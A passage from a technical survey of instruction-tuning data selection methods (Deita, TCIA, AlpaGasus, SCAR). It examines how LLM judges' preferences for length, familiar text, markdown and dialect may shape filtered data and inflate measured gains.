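| Demonstration, in order of $s$ | $q$ | $c$ | $s$ | Highest similarity to one already selected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that sorts a list | 4 | 4 | 16 | none selected yet | selected |
| Bulleted advice for the parent of a bored, gifted child | 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | selected |
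| Almost the same sorting program, for a reworded request | 4 | 3.5 | 14 | 0.96 | skipped |
| The chess-club reply to the same parent | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.93 | skipped |
| A birthday message for an animal lover | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.30 | selected |

Sorting by score alone would have selected both programs and the bulleted advice. Deita skips the repeated program and reaches the birthday message, which has the lowest score, so its selection covers three topics instead of two. But it also skips the chess-club reply, the only demonstration that offers a different kind of answer to a request already covered.

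The same numbers show why the direction of the inequality matters. If $d$ were a true distance and the printed rule were applied literally, the repeated program would have a distance of 0.04 and pass, so once the first program was in, the selection would be the same as with no diversity step. Argilla's version would select nothing, because no demonstration is at a distance of 0.9 from all the others. Lowering its threshold to 0.1 would select only the birthday message. Argilla measures distance to the entire pool rather than to the demonstrations already selected, so two near copies rule each other out.

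### Results of the controlled studies

Liu and colleagues tested each criterion on two pools of demonstrations. The better pool had about 300,000 from datasets behind leading open models, including ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, while the weaker had 100,000, just over half from Alpaca and the rest from Dolly and two other collections. They selected 6,000 demonstrations at a time, fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on them, and had GPT-4 grade the model out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations covering writing, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

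| How the 6,000 demonstrations were chosen | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| At random, from demonstrations with average scores | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| With the diversity step, from demonstrations with average scores | 6.17 | 4.68 |

Selecting for quality raised the grade by 0.74 in the weaker pool, compared with 0.35 in the better one. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the weaker pool having more poor demonstrations, which a filter can remove.

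To isolate the effect of diversity, the Deita researchers first limited each pool to demonstrations whose combined scores were close to the pool's average, so that the diversity step couldn't gain an advantage by picking higher-scoring examples. The diversity step still improved the grade by about a third of a point in both pools. A tagging method that adds a demonstration only if it brings a new topic or intention also beat random selection, with grades of 6.10 and 4.46 in the two pools.

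The full method scored 6.46 on the better pool with 6,000 demonstrations and 6.60 with 10,000. Selecting by complexity alone reached 6.27, so combining all three criteria added about 0.2, and the published scores do not show how much of that came from the diversity step. A model trained on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations scored only 4.29, but it had a sixth as much training data, and most of the better pool came from strong teacher models. AlpaGasus-style scoring of a 50,000-example sample did slightly worse than random selection.

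The advantage over random selection was larger with a newer base model. Mistral 7B scored 7.22 after training on 6,000 Deita demonstrations and 5.89 after training on 10,000 random ones. On four benchmarks with fixed answers, LLaMA 13B averaged 64.3 with 10,000 Deita demonstrations and 60.1 with 10,000 random ones. Most of that gain came from MMLU, the set of exam questions, where the score rose from 47 to 61. With LLaMA 2, the MMLU scores were almost identical and the average was only 1.4 points higher with Deita.

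Human judges saw a smaller difference. Four researchers, all colleagues, compared answers to 100 of LIMA's test prompts without knowing which model had written them. Deita won 34 comparisons against the model trained on randomly selected data, lost 23 and tied 43. Liu and colleagues call this a significant advantage, but if the models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would turn up nearly one time in five.

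They also varied the number of demonstrations. With 3,000, Deita matched a model trained on all 300,000. As they selected more, performance rose further and then fell. Liu and colleagues conclude that even a good pool contains a limited amount of data that is useful for alignment. The fall may also be due to how GPT-4 grades answers. Each extra demonstration has a lower score than the ones before it, so a larger selection contains more short, plain answers, and GPT-4 may give lower grades to a model that has learned to write them. MT-Bench grades answers individually and doesn't measure their range.

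### What the diversity step protects

Liu and colleagues introduced the diversity step because an assistant should be able to handle many kinds of request. The step is well suited to this across-prompt diversity. If a pool contains 5,000 similar requests for sorting programs, Deita will take a few and leave room for other subjects. Whether it also preserves different answers to the same request depends on what goes into the embedding.

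The Deita paper defines a data point as an instruction with its answer and computes distances between data points, which suggests that Deita embeds both. Argilla reads the method this way and embeds the whole conversation. The released code from hkust-nlp also has a setting for embedding only the answer, and the documentation doesn't state which setting produced the published results.

If Deita embeds both together, a second answer to the same instruction starts with a high similarity to the first because they share the instruction. A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an embedding is the average of two parts, with the instruction contributing a share $f$ and the answer the rest, and that the parts have equal length and the instruction is unrelated to either answer. If the two answers have similarity $a$, the two demonstrations have similarity

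$$\frac{f^2 + (1-f)^2 a}{f^2 + (1-f)^2}.$$

If the answers have nothing in common ($a = 0$), the similarity of the two demonstrations still reaches 0.9 once the instruction makes up three quarters of the text. A request that includes a long report to summarise would easily reach that proportion, so Deita would skip any second summary, however different. Two answers to one question usually share a subject, and if their similarity is 0.8, the similarity of the demonstrations reaches 0.9 when the instruction and the answer are equally long. LLaMA's embeddings are not simple averages like this, so the calculation illustrates the risk but doesn't establish how often it occurs. Nobody appears to have counted how many second answers Deita skips.

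Embedding only the answer would let Deita keep the chess-club reply if its wording differed enough from the bulleted list. But short answers such as "Yes." look alike whatever the question was, so Deita would keep only one of them.

These pools probably contain few second answers to the same instruction. Similar instructions are more common, and a model learns much of its variety from them. Deita may treat two demonstrations with similar instructions as near copies because they concern the same topic. When it does, it always keeps the one with the higher score, because it considers that one first. If the quality scorer gives higher scores to detailed lists, Deita selects the lists and then rejects plain paragraphs on the same topic. An unusual answer therefore has a better chance of being selected on a rare topic, where no similar demonstration ranks above it, than on a common one.

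How much this happens depends on how well embeddings reflect style as well as topic. Liu and colleagues compared LLaMA's embeddings with those of E5, a model built to represent the meaning of sentences. With LLaMA, results stayed well above random selection for every threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, but with E5 they fell markedly when the threshold changed. They speculate that LLaMA's embeddings also capture features that matter for fine-tuning, but they did not test whether style is one of them. *On Representation Redundancy in ...* (2026) reports that much of the information in such embeddings is redundant. Its method compresses them before selecting data and gets better results than earlier embedding-based selectors. Raw distances are therefore evidently an imperfect guide to which demonstrations differ in useful ways.

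### Keeping only the best answer to each instruction

Deita may discard a second answer to the same instruction as a side effect. Some developers do this deliberately. They collect several answers to every instruction and keep only the one that a judge scores highest. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *TCIA* to train models at Zoom for tasks such as summarising meetings.

Most of Ma and colleagues' method concerns the instructions. They split one instruction for each task into a basic request and constraints, such as a word limit or a required format. A program then added, removed and replaced constraints to produce 2,000 different instructions, and paired each with five inputs, such as excerpts from conversations. Four models wrote the answers: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A judge rated every answer from 1 to 5 for general quality, helpfulness,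 instruction following, uncertainty and truthfulness. The researchers kept only the answer with the highest average for each pair of instruction and input, which left 10,000 demonstrations per task.

Keeping only the best answer to each instruction removes within-prompt diversity completely, even if the judge has no stylistic preference. A cutoff can keep two good answers to the same instruction, whereas this method drops an answer that averages 4.6 if another averages 4.8.

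A judge with a consistent preference also makes answers to different instructions more alike. Suppose 30% of candidate answers are plain paragraphs, the rest are bulleted lists, and the judge always prefers a list. With one candidate per instruction, 30% of the demonstrations would be paragraphs. With four independent candidates, the judge picks a paragraph only if all four are paragraphs, which has probability $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%. A model that fits this data well would almost always write a list. A weaker preference would have a smaller effect, and a judge with no format preference would leave the share at 30%.

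Ma and colleagues measure diversity only among the instructions, as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity for pairs of instructions. After one round of changes to the constraints, the average was about 0.85, and after three it was still about 0.8. With the method used for WizardLM, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an instruction, the average began at about 0.79 and fell below 0.65 on two of the four tasks.

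Training on the more varied instructions made the model more adaptable. Ma and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on formatting constraints that had not appeared in training.

| New constraint | One fixed instruction | WizardLM's instructions | TCIA's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a numbered list | 0.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Give at most five bullet points | 29.4% | 61.2% | 87.6% |
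| Group the output by entity | 42.6% | 64.9% | 82.7% |

The percentages are the share of outputs that fully met the constraint. On Zoom's four internal tasks, the TCIA model also scored 8.7% higher on average than the model trained with a fixed instruction. These useful gains come from varied instructions. All three models learned from answers that had passed the same best-answer filter, so the comparison does not measure the filter's effect. A model that writes a numbered list whenever a user asks for one may still give nearly identical summaries when the user leaves the format open.

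The discarded answers may have been worth keeping. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues found that, with a limited budget for human labelling, collecting more responses to fewer prompts worked better than using more prompts. They were studying alignment with human preferences, where a model can learn from the differences between several responses to one prompt. A model can't do this when supervised fine-tuning uses only the best answer.

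## What high scores reward and whether the measured gains hold

When ChatGPT took half a point off an Alpaca answer, it usually cited a lack of detail, and Deita's scorer learned quality from answers that ChatGPT had expanded. Neither shows what raises a score, since ChatGPT gave its reasons after the score and an expanded answer may really be better. The clearest evidence comes from comparing equally correct answers that differ in length, phrasing, layout or dialect. Most of these comparisons test models that judge finished assistants, but they are also relevant to filtering because developers use the same kinds of model to select demonstrations.

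### Length and detail

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca demonstrations with the longest answers. GPT-4 compared this model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole dataset. Shen read 50 of the comparisons that the long-answer model had won. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well, and GPT-4 chose the winner because it was more detailed. Shen agreed that the detail made these answers more helpful. In four other cases, GPT-4 preferred a worse answer because it contained more detail.

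About two thirds of the sampled wins therefore came from added detail rather than from meeting the request better. Whether that counts as a bias depends on the user, since someone who wanted a quick reply might have chosen the shorter answer.

Shen also removed "level of details" from GPT-4's criteria and told it to ignore length. The new verdicts agreed with the old ones 94% of the time. Shen concludes that the original prompt had not biased the evaluation, but the verdicts would also agree if GPT-4 kept favoring longer answers despite the instruction. The same doubt applies to AlpaGasus's second evaluation prompt, which also told GPT-4 to disregard length.

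Padding is a stricter test because it adds length without adding content. Shen cites an earlier experiment in which models judged answers lengthened by repetition. ChatGPT and Claude failed more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 failed 8% of the time. ChatGPT's failure rate matters most here because ChatGPT supplied the scores for both AlpaGasus and Deita.

Yet *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT gave most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers an AlpaGasus-style score of only 3.5, a full point below the cutoff, so length alone did not earn a high score. The rating prompt may explain part of this, because it asks about accuracy and shows one answer at a time, so ChatGPT never sees a shorter alternative. Long answers also have more room for mistakes. And by Shen's count, about 70% of the instructions behind them ask the model to write, generate,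 create or compose something, and accuracy is hard to define for tasks such as writing a poem.

AlpaGasus's filter therefore seems to penalise brevity in some factual answers without favouring length everywhere, as Deita's scorer is more likely to do.

### Familiar text

A judge might also favour text with low perplexity, meaning text it would be likely to generate itself. If so, an unusually phrased answer scores lower even when its content is good.

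Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. They first measured how much eight judges favoured their own answers. Their measure is the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge agrees} \mid \text{people chose the judge's answer}) - P(\text{judge agrees} \mid \text{people chose the other answer}).$$

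Of the eight judges, GPT-4 had the highest bias toward its own answers. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had chosen its answer and 42.5% when they had not, a difference of 0.52. Some of this gap may not be bias. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so some of the votes against it were probably close calls where a fair judge could disagree. Three of the judges had a slight bias against their own answers.

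To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by their difference in perplexity and compared the choices of six of the judges with people's choices in each group. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested afterwards. For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Comparing judges with people controls for some differences in quality, but answers with different perplexities may also differ in length and layout. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the study gives no direct evidence on whether familiarity affects the judge that AlpaGasus used.

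People have a similar preference, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues call typicality bias (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025). They argue from cognitive psychology that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and they tested this on preference datasets, where annotators have marked the better of two answers. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, annotators tend to choose the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the two answers are matched on correctness. More data would not remove the bias, because a scoring model that reproduced the annotators' preferences perfectly would reproduce this one too.

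Developers train many assistants on such preferences and then use assistants as judges, so the bias could pass from people to filters. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether training has this effect. They followed two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and then training on preferences. Each version wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers then fitted

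$$p_x = a + b\,(\text{surprise}_x - \text{surprise}_y) + c\,(\log \text{length}_x - \log \text{length}_y),$$

where $p_x$ is the probability that the judge picks story $x$ over story $y$, and surprise is the average negative log probability per token. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held fixed.

Training made the models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed their preference for predictable stories when they judged which of two was better. OLMo-2 moved slightly toward the predictable story ($b$ went from −0.057 to −0.069), and Zephyr moved away from it (+0.024 to +0.076). OLMo-2's preference amounted to two or three percentage points on an average pair. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten writing prompts. Training could have increased the preference for predictable stories by up to about 5 points on the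 most unequal pairs, but a large effect is unlikely in these models. Training did make their judgments more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

Asking the trained judges which story was more creative did not help either. They no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. A developer who has a small judge reward creativity in order to keep unusual answers might end up keeping nonsense. Results could differ with larger judges or other kinds of text.

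Familiarity also does not account for some of judges' other preferences.

- *Language.* *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a slight correlation, between −0.3 and −0.4, between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. The judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones when that difference was the same.
- *Own answers.* In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own work among the answers they found most predictable. The ratio measuring this, where 1 is neutral, was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on medical ones.
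- *Labels.* *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed only the stated author of a text, and the scores moved although the text stayed the same.

Length complicates all such measurements because the opening tokens of a text are hard to predict, and in a short text they make up much of the average. When Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored stories without the writing prompt in front, a one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely surprising. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they selected the demonstrations whose answers had the highest perplexity. Most of these answers were very short, and models trained on them scored only 4.06 and 1.89 out of 10 on MT-Bench with the two pools, far below models trained on randomly selected demonstrations. A judge that gives short answers low scores can therefore appear to be penalizing unfamiliar content.

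### Layout

The effect of layout is easier to isolate, because a researcher can reformat an answer without changing its content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. Four judges strongly preferred markdown, with biases from +0.40 to +0.76, where 0 is neutral. GPT-4o was close to neutral at +0.10. Every judge's preference for layout was much larger than any preference for length or for an answer's position.

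Two people judged 30 of the same pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human average could easily be off by ten points, but the judges at the top of that range exceeded it by much more.

Other studies found that people like formatting much more. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports that human annotators strongly preferred longer answers and answers with lists, and that simulated annotators built from language models had the same preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models (models trained on human preferences to score answers) strongly preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis. The results may differ because *Judging the Judges* kept the content fixed. When content also varies, the answer with a list may contain more information.

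*From Lists to Emojis* also tested how such a preference spreads, and found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant bias. Best-of-n sampling, which Ma and colleagues used for Zoom, keeps only the highest-scoring of several answers. It easily exploited the bias, since changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

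### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how reward models treat African American Language and what they call White Mainstream English. They used paired texts, with the dialect versions partly machine-translated and partly written by people. The reward models were 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences on the African American Language texts, and often scored them lower than their mainstream counterparts. The models also steered conversations towards mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language.

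Even if both dialects had the same average score, lower accuracy would still matter because noisier scores make a filter discard more good answers by mistake.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found a less uniform pattern. A reward model that scored only meaning would give the dialect and standard English versions of a text the same reward. Most of the models tested showed a gap, but every model favoured the dialect on some tasks and standard English on others. In isolation, words that occur only in dialect scored 0.55 higher on average than words that occur only in standard English, so vocabulary alone can't explain a penalty on whole texts.

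A filter with these preferences would remove too many dialect answers on some subjects and keep too many on others, and a dataset-wide average could hide both errors. It is uncertain how far this applies to AlpaGasus, because it used ChatGPT with a written rating prompt instead of a reward model.

### How a shared preference produces a win

A preference in the filter shapes the training data. If the evaluator has the same preference, it can then report an improvement that consists partly or wholly of the model having learned to satisfy it. Suppose an evaluator's grade is the sum of an answer's correctness $c$ and a style score $s$ with weight $\lambda$. If filtering changes the model's average correctness by $\Delta c$ and its average style score by $\Delta s$, the grade changes by

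$$\Delta g = \Delta c + \lambda\,\Delta s.$$

In a hypothetical case where an evaluator's grade is correctness plus half the style score, a model whose correctness falls by 0.2 and whose style score rises by 1 gets a grade 0.3 higher, even though it has become less accurate. A second evaluator would expose the problem only if it gave less weight to the same style.

Related models are more likely to share a preference. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested judges on student models trained on another model's output. The model that generated this output was either the judge itself, a member of the same family, or linked to the judge by inheritance. In all three cases, the judges were biased towards the students trained on the related model's output. The paper describes this bias as harder to detect than previously identified biases in judges.

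In the main AlpaGasus experiment, the teacher (text-davinci-003), the filter (ChatGPT) and the evaluator (GPT-4) were all OpenAI models. AlpaGasus and Alpaca were both trained on the teacher's answers, so an evaluator bias toward its style should have helped both and can't by itself explain the result. But ChatGPT may have shared GPT-4's bias toward detailed answers, which could have inflated AlpaGasus's measured gain.

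If the measured gains came only from such a match, selecting data by ChatGPT's scores should reliably beat random selection when GPT-4 is the evaluator. A simple rule that selects directly for the shared feature should also work about as well as the scores. Researchers have made these comparisons in several experiments.

### Random and longest-answer selection

In their tests for Deita, Liu and colleagues also applied AlpaGasus-style scoring to a random sample of 50,000 demonstrations from each pool. The table gives the MT-Bench grades of the resulting models.

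| How the 6,000 demonstrations were chosen | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| AlpaGasus-style scores, from 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Deita's quality scorer, from 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Longest answers, from the whole pool | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Deita's quality scorer, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

AlpaGasus-style selection did worse than random selection in both pools. Selecting from a sample was fair to the random baseline, because 6,000 random demonstrations from a random 50,000 are still a random sample of the whole pool. But it limited how selective the filter could be, and Deita's own scorer lost over 0.3 points under the same restriction. Even so, Deita's scorer at least matched random selection from 50,000 demonstrations, unlike AlpaGasus-style selection.

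This result counts against a simple version of the circularity argument, because selecting data with ChatGPT didn't help even though GPT-4 graded the model. It counts equally against treating AlpaGasus's scores as a general measure of useful training data. Selecting the longest answers, which are easy to find, came within 0.02 of Deita's quality scorer in the weaker pool, but not in the better one.

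Zhao and colleagues focused on answer length. They fine-tuned separate copies of LLaMA 2 7B on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers, the 1,000 with the highest AlpaGasus-style scores, LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and all of Alpaca. GPT-4 compared the models on 1,030 instructions from five test sets. The model trained on the longest answers performed best, beating the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons and losing in 28.3%. It also came out ahead when PaLM 2, a Google model, judged the answers. AlpaGasus's cutoff would have excluded most of the 1,000 longest answers.

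Zhao and colleagues argue that longer output alone does not explain the wins, because their model's answers were about as long as LIMA's. Their next experiment shows how much presentation can contribute. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise each of the 1,000 answers and write a better one "while preserving the same content". The prompt suggested more suitable detail, bullet points and comprehensive wording. Averaged over three base models, the model trained on the rewritten answers beat LIMA in 59.9% of comparisons and lost in 20.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have corrected some mistakes, but the prompt asked mostly for changes in style, structure and detail.

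Shen ran similar tests on three datasets and included random selection. Each score below is 1 plus the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, so a score above 1 is an improvement over the same number of random demonstrations.

| Dataset and number selected | High ChatGPT scores | Varied instructions | Longest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
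| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 1.25 |

Selecting the longest answers always helped more than selecting by ChatGPT's scores, which usually helped a little. Models trained on the shortest answers scored no higher than 0.21 against models trained on the full datasets, which means that their losses exceeded their wins by at least 79% of the test set.

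These results are consistent with an evaluator that rewards detail, whether the training answers were selected by a judge or by word count. They are also consistent with Zhao and colleagues' explanation that longer answers contain more for a model to learn from and are harder to memorise. Both explanations predict that the model trained on longer answers will win, so GPT-4's comparisons can't distinguish between them.

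### Selection from very large pools

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found that selection methods often produced results within the range of random samples when the pool was very large, even though a larger pool has more good demonstrations to find and more poor ones to avoid. Methods that aimed for diversity usually beat those that aimed for quality, but they could be slow, and one took about seven days to choose 50,000 demonstrations.

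*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested methods for selecting 10,000 demonstrations from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million. Several methods, including one based on perplexity, did worse with the larger pool. Random selection did too, with a balanced sample averaging 42.2 over seven tasks with the small pool and 41.1 with the large one. The best method overall, RDS, selects demonstrations whose internal representation in a model resembles that of examples from the target task, so it measures relevance to a known task rather than answer quality.

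Results also depend on the test conditions. *Chasing Random* (2024) compared selection strategies across different datasets, budgets and benchmarks, and found that none consistently beat random sampling. Selecting the data often used more resources than training on all of it. A random sample preserves the pool's mixture of tasks and styles, which may be why it is hard to beat when the pool is already reasonably good.

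These large-scale studies mostly concern methods other than AlpaGasus's, so they don't directly refute its results. They do make random selection an essential comparison.

### Answer length relative to prompt length

A newer experiment measured training value partly without a judge. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures of a demonstration:

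- its total length
- the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt (the response ratio)
- how similar in meaning the prompt and answer are
- how rare the words in the answer are

For each measure, they sorted the demonstrations and divided them into low, middle and high groups with roughly equal numbers of tokens. They then trained a separate model on each group and recorded how well it predicted held-out answers. With two base models and two datasets, this took 48 training runs.

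The response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Models trained on the group with the highest ratios had the lowest perplexity on held-out answers. Similarity between prompt and answer also looked useful on one dataset, but much of its success came from overlap with the response ratio. On the other dataset, FLAN, the group with middling similarity did best, and it contained nearly half of the demonstrations with the highest response ratios. When the researchers removed those demonstrations, the group lost its advantage. Removing the demonstrations with the highest similarity hardly affected the results for the response ratio.

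Even in the high-ratio groups, answers were short, with a median of 9 tokens on one dataset and 24.5 on the other. The remaining answers had medians of 1 and 3 tokens, because many were labels such as "Yes" or "positive". Most demonstrations with a high ratio were short overall and had short prompts. So the experiment compares brief answers with one-word labels, which is quite different from the choice in AlpaGasus between a one-sentence definition and a paragraph.

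The method also gives high ratios a simple advantage. Each group had the same total number of tokens, but models learn mainly from the answer tokens. Going by the medians, answers made up about 6% of a typical demonstration in the high group on the first dataset and 0.6% in the others, so the model trained on the high group had around ten times as much answer text to learn from. Necula and colleagues give much the same explanation, which they call "answer-dense supervision".

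The evidence from the judge was weaker. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the models' answers to 100 held-out tasks and was told not to reward length unless the task called for it. Models trained on examples with high response ratios ranked near the top in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Necula and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed and trained on a tenth of each dataset, so another run might rank some of the groups differently. They warn against using the ratio as a universal filter because it could undervalue shorter answers that are correct and useful.

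### Evidence that filters make real improvements

Some of what a filter removes is plainly bad, such as Alpaca's empty outputs. Mathematics is a useful test of this because whether a calculation is correct doesn't depend on its style. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained small classifiers to predict a large model's scores for solutions to mathematics and science problems, including scores for logic and factual accuracy as well as fluency. Using these classifiers to filter faulty solutions out of training data led to measurable gains after fine-tuning.

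Benchmarks with fixed answers also give some support, because their scores don't depend on layout. AlpaGasus did slightly better than random selection on these, and Shen found the same with subsets of Alpaca. Over seven benchmarks, selection by ChatGPT's scores averaged 48.1, only 0.2 points above random selection at 47.9, while the full dataset averaged 46.2. Selecting the longest answers averaged 49.9, so their advantage can't be due entirely to bias in GPT-4's ratings.

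Human raters have also mostly favoured models trained on the selected data. People preferred AlpaGasus to Alpaca almost twice as often as the reverse. Zhao and colleagues collected 425 human preferences between their long-answer model and one trained on all of Alpaca. The long-answer model won 71% of them, although the raters had been told not to consider length. These results make it harder to dismiss the gains as an artefact of using a language model as the judge. People may still share some of the judge's preferences, as the work on typicality bias and lists indicates. If they do, they like the filtered model's answers more on average, but both they and the judge may still give a low score to an acceptable but unusual answer.

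The largest advantage for a filtered model in human evaluation comes from *M-DaQ* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used Alpaca translated into 18 languages. Its quality scorer learned from pairs of original answers and expert revisions. The originals contained factual errors, clumsy translations and advice that did not suit the local culture, so a low score often reflected a real fault. The revisions were also more comprehensive, so the scorer could have learned to reward comprehensiveness too. The researchers then selected high-scoring demonstrations, adding some from topics not yet covered.

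Native speakers of six languages compared the filtered model with one trained on all the data, and the filtered model's win rate was between 78% and 85% on the three tests. When a language model judged the answers in all 18 languages, the win rate was between 60% and 63%. If the gain had only reflected the judge model's preferences, the win rate among human evaluators should have been lower. However, the rates count ties as wins, which inflates the filtered model's results: two equally good models that tied on 40% of prompts would each have a win rate of 70%.

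The comparison was with the full dataset, so it can't separate the effect of choosing good demonstrations from that of using fewer. In a further test by the same researchers, the model did best when they trained it on 1,000 selected demonstrations. Its average win rate was 10.1% lower with 10,000 selected demonstrations, but only 6.2% lower with all 52,000 unfiltered ones.

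## Selecting for a consistent style on purpose

AlpaGasus and Deita select for answer quality, and any house style in their data is a side effect. Two later methods select for uniformity more directly. SCAR chooses demonstrations written in a consistent style, and GRAPE chooses the answers to which the model to be trained already assigns the highest probability. Both produced better assistants from less data, and together they are the strongest case for the benefit of uniform demonstrations.

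### Two components of style

*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) divides the style of an answer into two components. Linguistic form is how the answer presents its material, including connecting words, tone, sentence structure, punctuation and layout. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is, given the instruction. When someone asks about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5-Turbo predictably offers merge sort or quicksort. People offer those too, but some suggest Stooge sort, a notoriously slow algorithm, or an idea of their own. "Style" in SCAR therefore includes the choice of ideas, which most readers would call content.

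The researchers measured surprisal as an answer's perplexity under Llama 3 8B. They measured form with several statistics, such as how often an answer repeats its function words ("the", "however", "of"). A dataset is consistent if these values vary little across its answers.

### Changing the style while quality stays about the same

To test whether consistency helps, Li and colleagues prepared three answers to each instruction. A person wrote the first. A chat model wrote the second by rephrasing the person's answer, prompted to keep its meaning, which should change the form but not the content. The chat model wrote the third without seeing the person's answer, so both form and content could differ. The researchers dropped instructions where rewriting had noticeably altered the perplexity, which left 944 programming questions from Stack Exchange and 407 instructions from LIMA.

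They fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B on the programming answers and tested it on HumanEval and MultiPL-E, which run the model's programs to see whether they work. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA answers and tested it on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Llama 3 70B judged the model's AlpacaEval answers against GPT-4's, with a correction for length. GPT-4 also rated 100 examples from each training set for helpfulness and correctness. These are the results when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the chat model.

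| Training answers | Standard deviation of perplexity (LIMA) | Helpfulness, correctness (LIMA) | Win rate against GPT-4 | Programs correct on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.53 | 3.86, 4.14 | 1.9% | 26.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.52 | 3.79, 4.00 | 3.6% | 29.8% |
| Written directly by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.64 | 3.91, 4.16 | 5.7% | 31.0% |

The quality ratings hardly differ, but the models trained on more uniform answers did better. Rewriting alone accounts for a little under half of the total gain in win rate and about three quarters of the gain in programming. The programming result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a judge.

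The average perplexity of the LIMA answers also fell, from 4.42 for people's answers to 4.02 after rewriting and 2.51 for direct answers. The direct answers were thus more predictable as well as more alike, and either property could have helped.

Answers from a weaker model, Llama 2 13B, show how far a consistent style can make up for lower quality. Its direct answers to the programming questions were poor, with ratings below 2, and CodeLlama learned no more from them than from people's answers. Its answers to LIMA's instructions were only somewhat worse than people's, with ratings of 3.29 for helpfulness and 3.48 for correctness. Yet the model trained on them had a win rate of 6.2%, over three times that of the model trained on people's answers. A consistent style may outweigh a moderate loss of quality, or the judge may have rewarded the style itself.

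### How SCAR's ranker learns

SCAR turns this finding into a filter. A small neural network, the ranker, gives every demonstration a score $R(x, y)$ for instruction $x$ and answer $y$. It learns from the same three kinds of answer and should put direct answers above rewritten ones, and rewritten ones above people's. For each pair in which $y^a$ should beat $y^b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha - R(x, y^a) + R(x, y^b)\big),$$

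which reaches zero once the preferred answer leads by a margin of $\alpha$. A pair counts only if both answers exceed a quality threshold, based on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings of helpfulness and correctness. Without this condition, a ranker trained on Llama 2 13B's answers tended to select consistent but wrong or unhelpful examples.

The ranker represents form using the answer alone, and surprisal using the instruction and answer together. A second loss term encourages it to keep these representations separate by treating a rewritten answer as close to the direct answer in form and close to the person's answer in surprisal. The last layer combines them into one score.

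The ranker scores each demonstration separately, by how closely it resembles GPT-3.5-Turbo's direct answers. The selected answers are consistent with one another because they all resemble the same model's answers. A thousand plain paragraphs by one careful writer would also be consistent, but the ranker would probably give them low scores.

### What small subsets achieved

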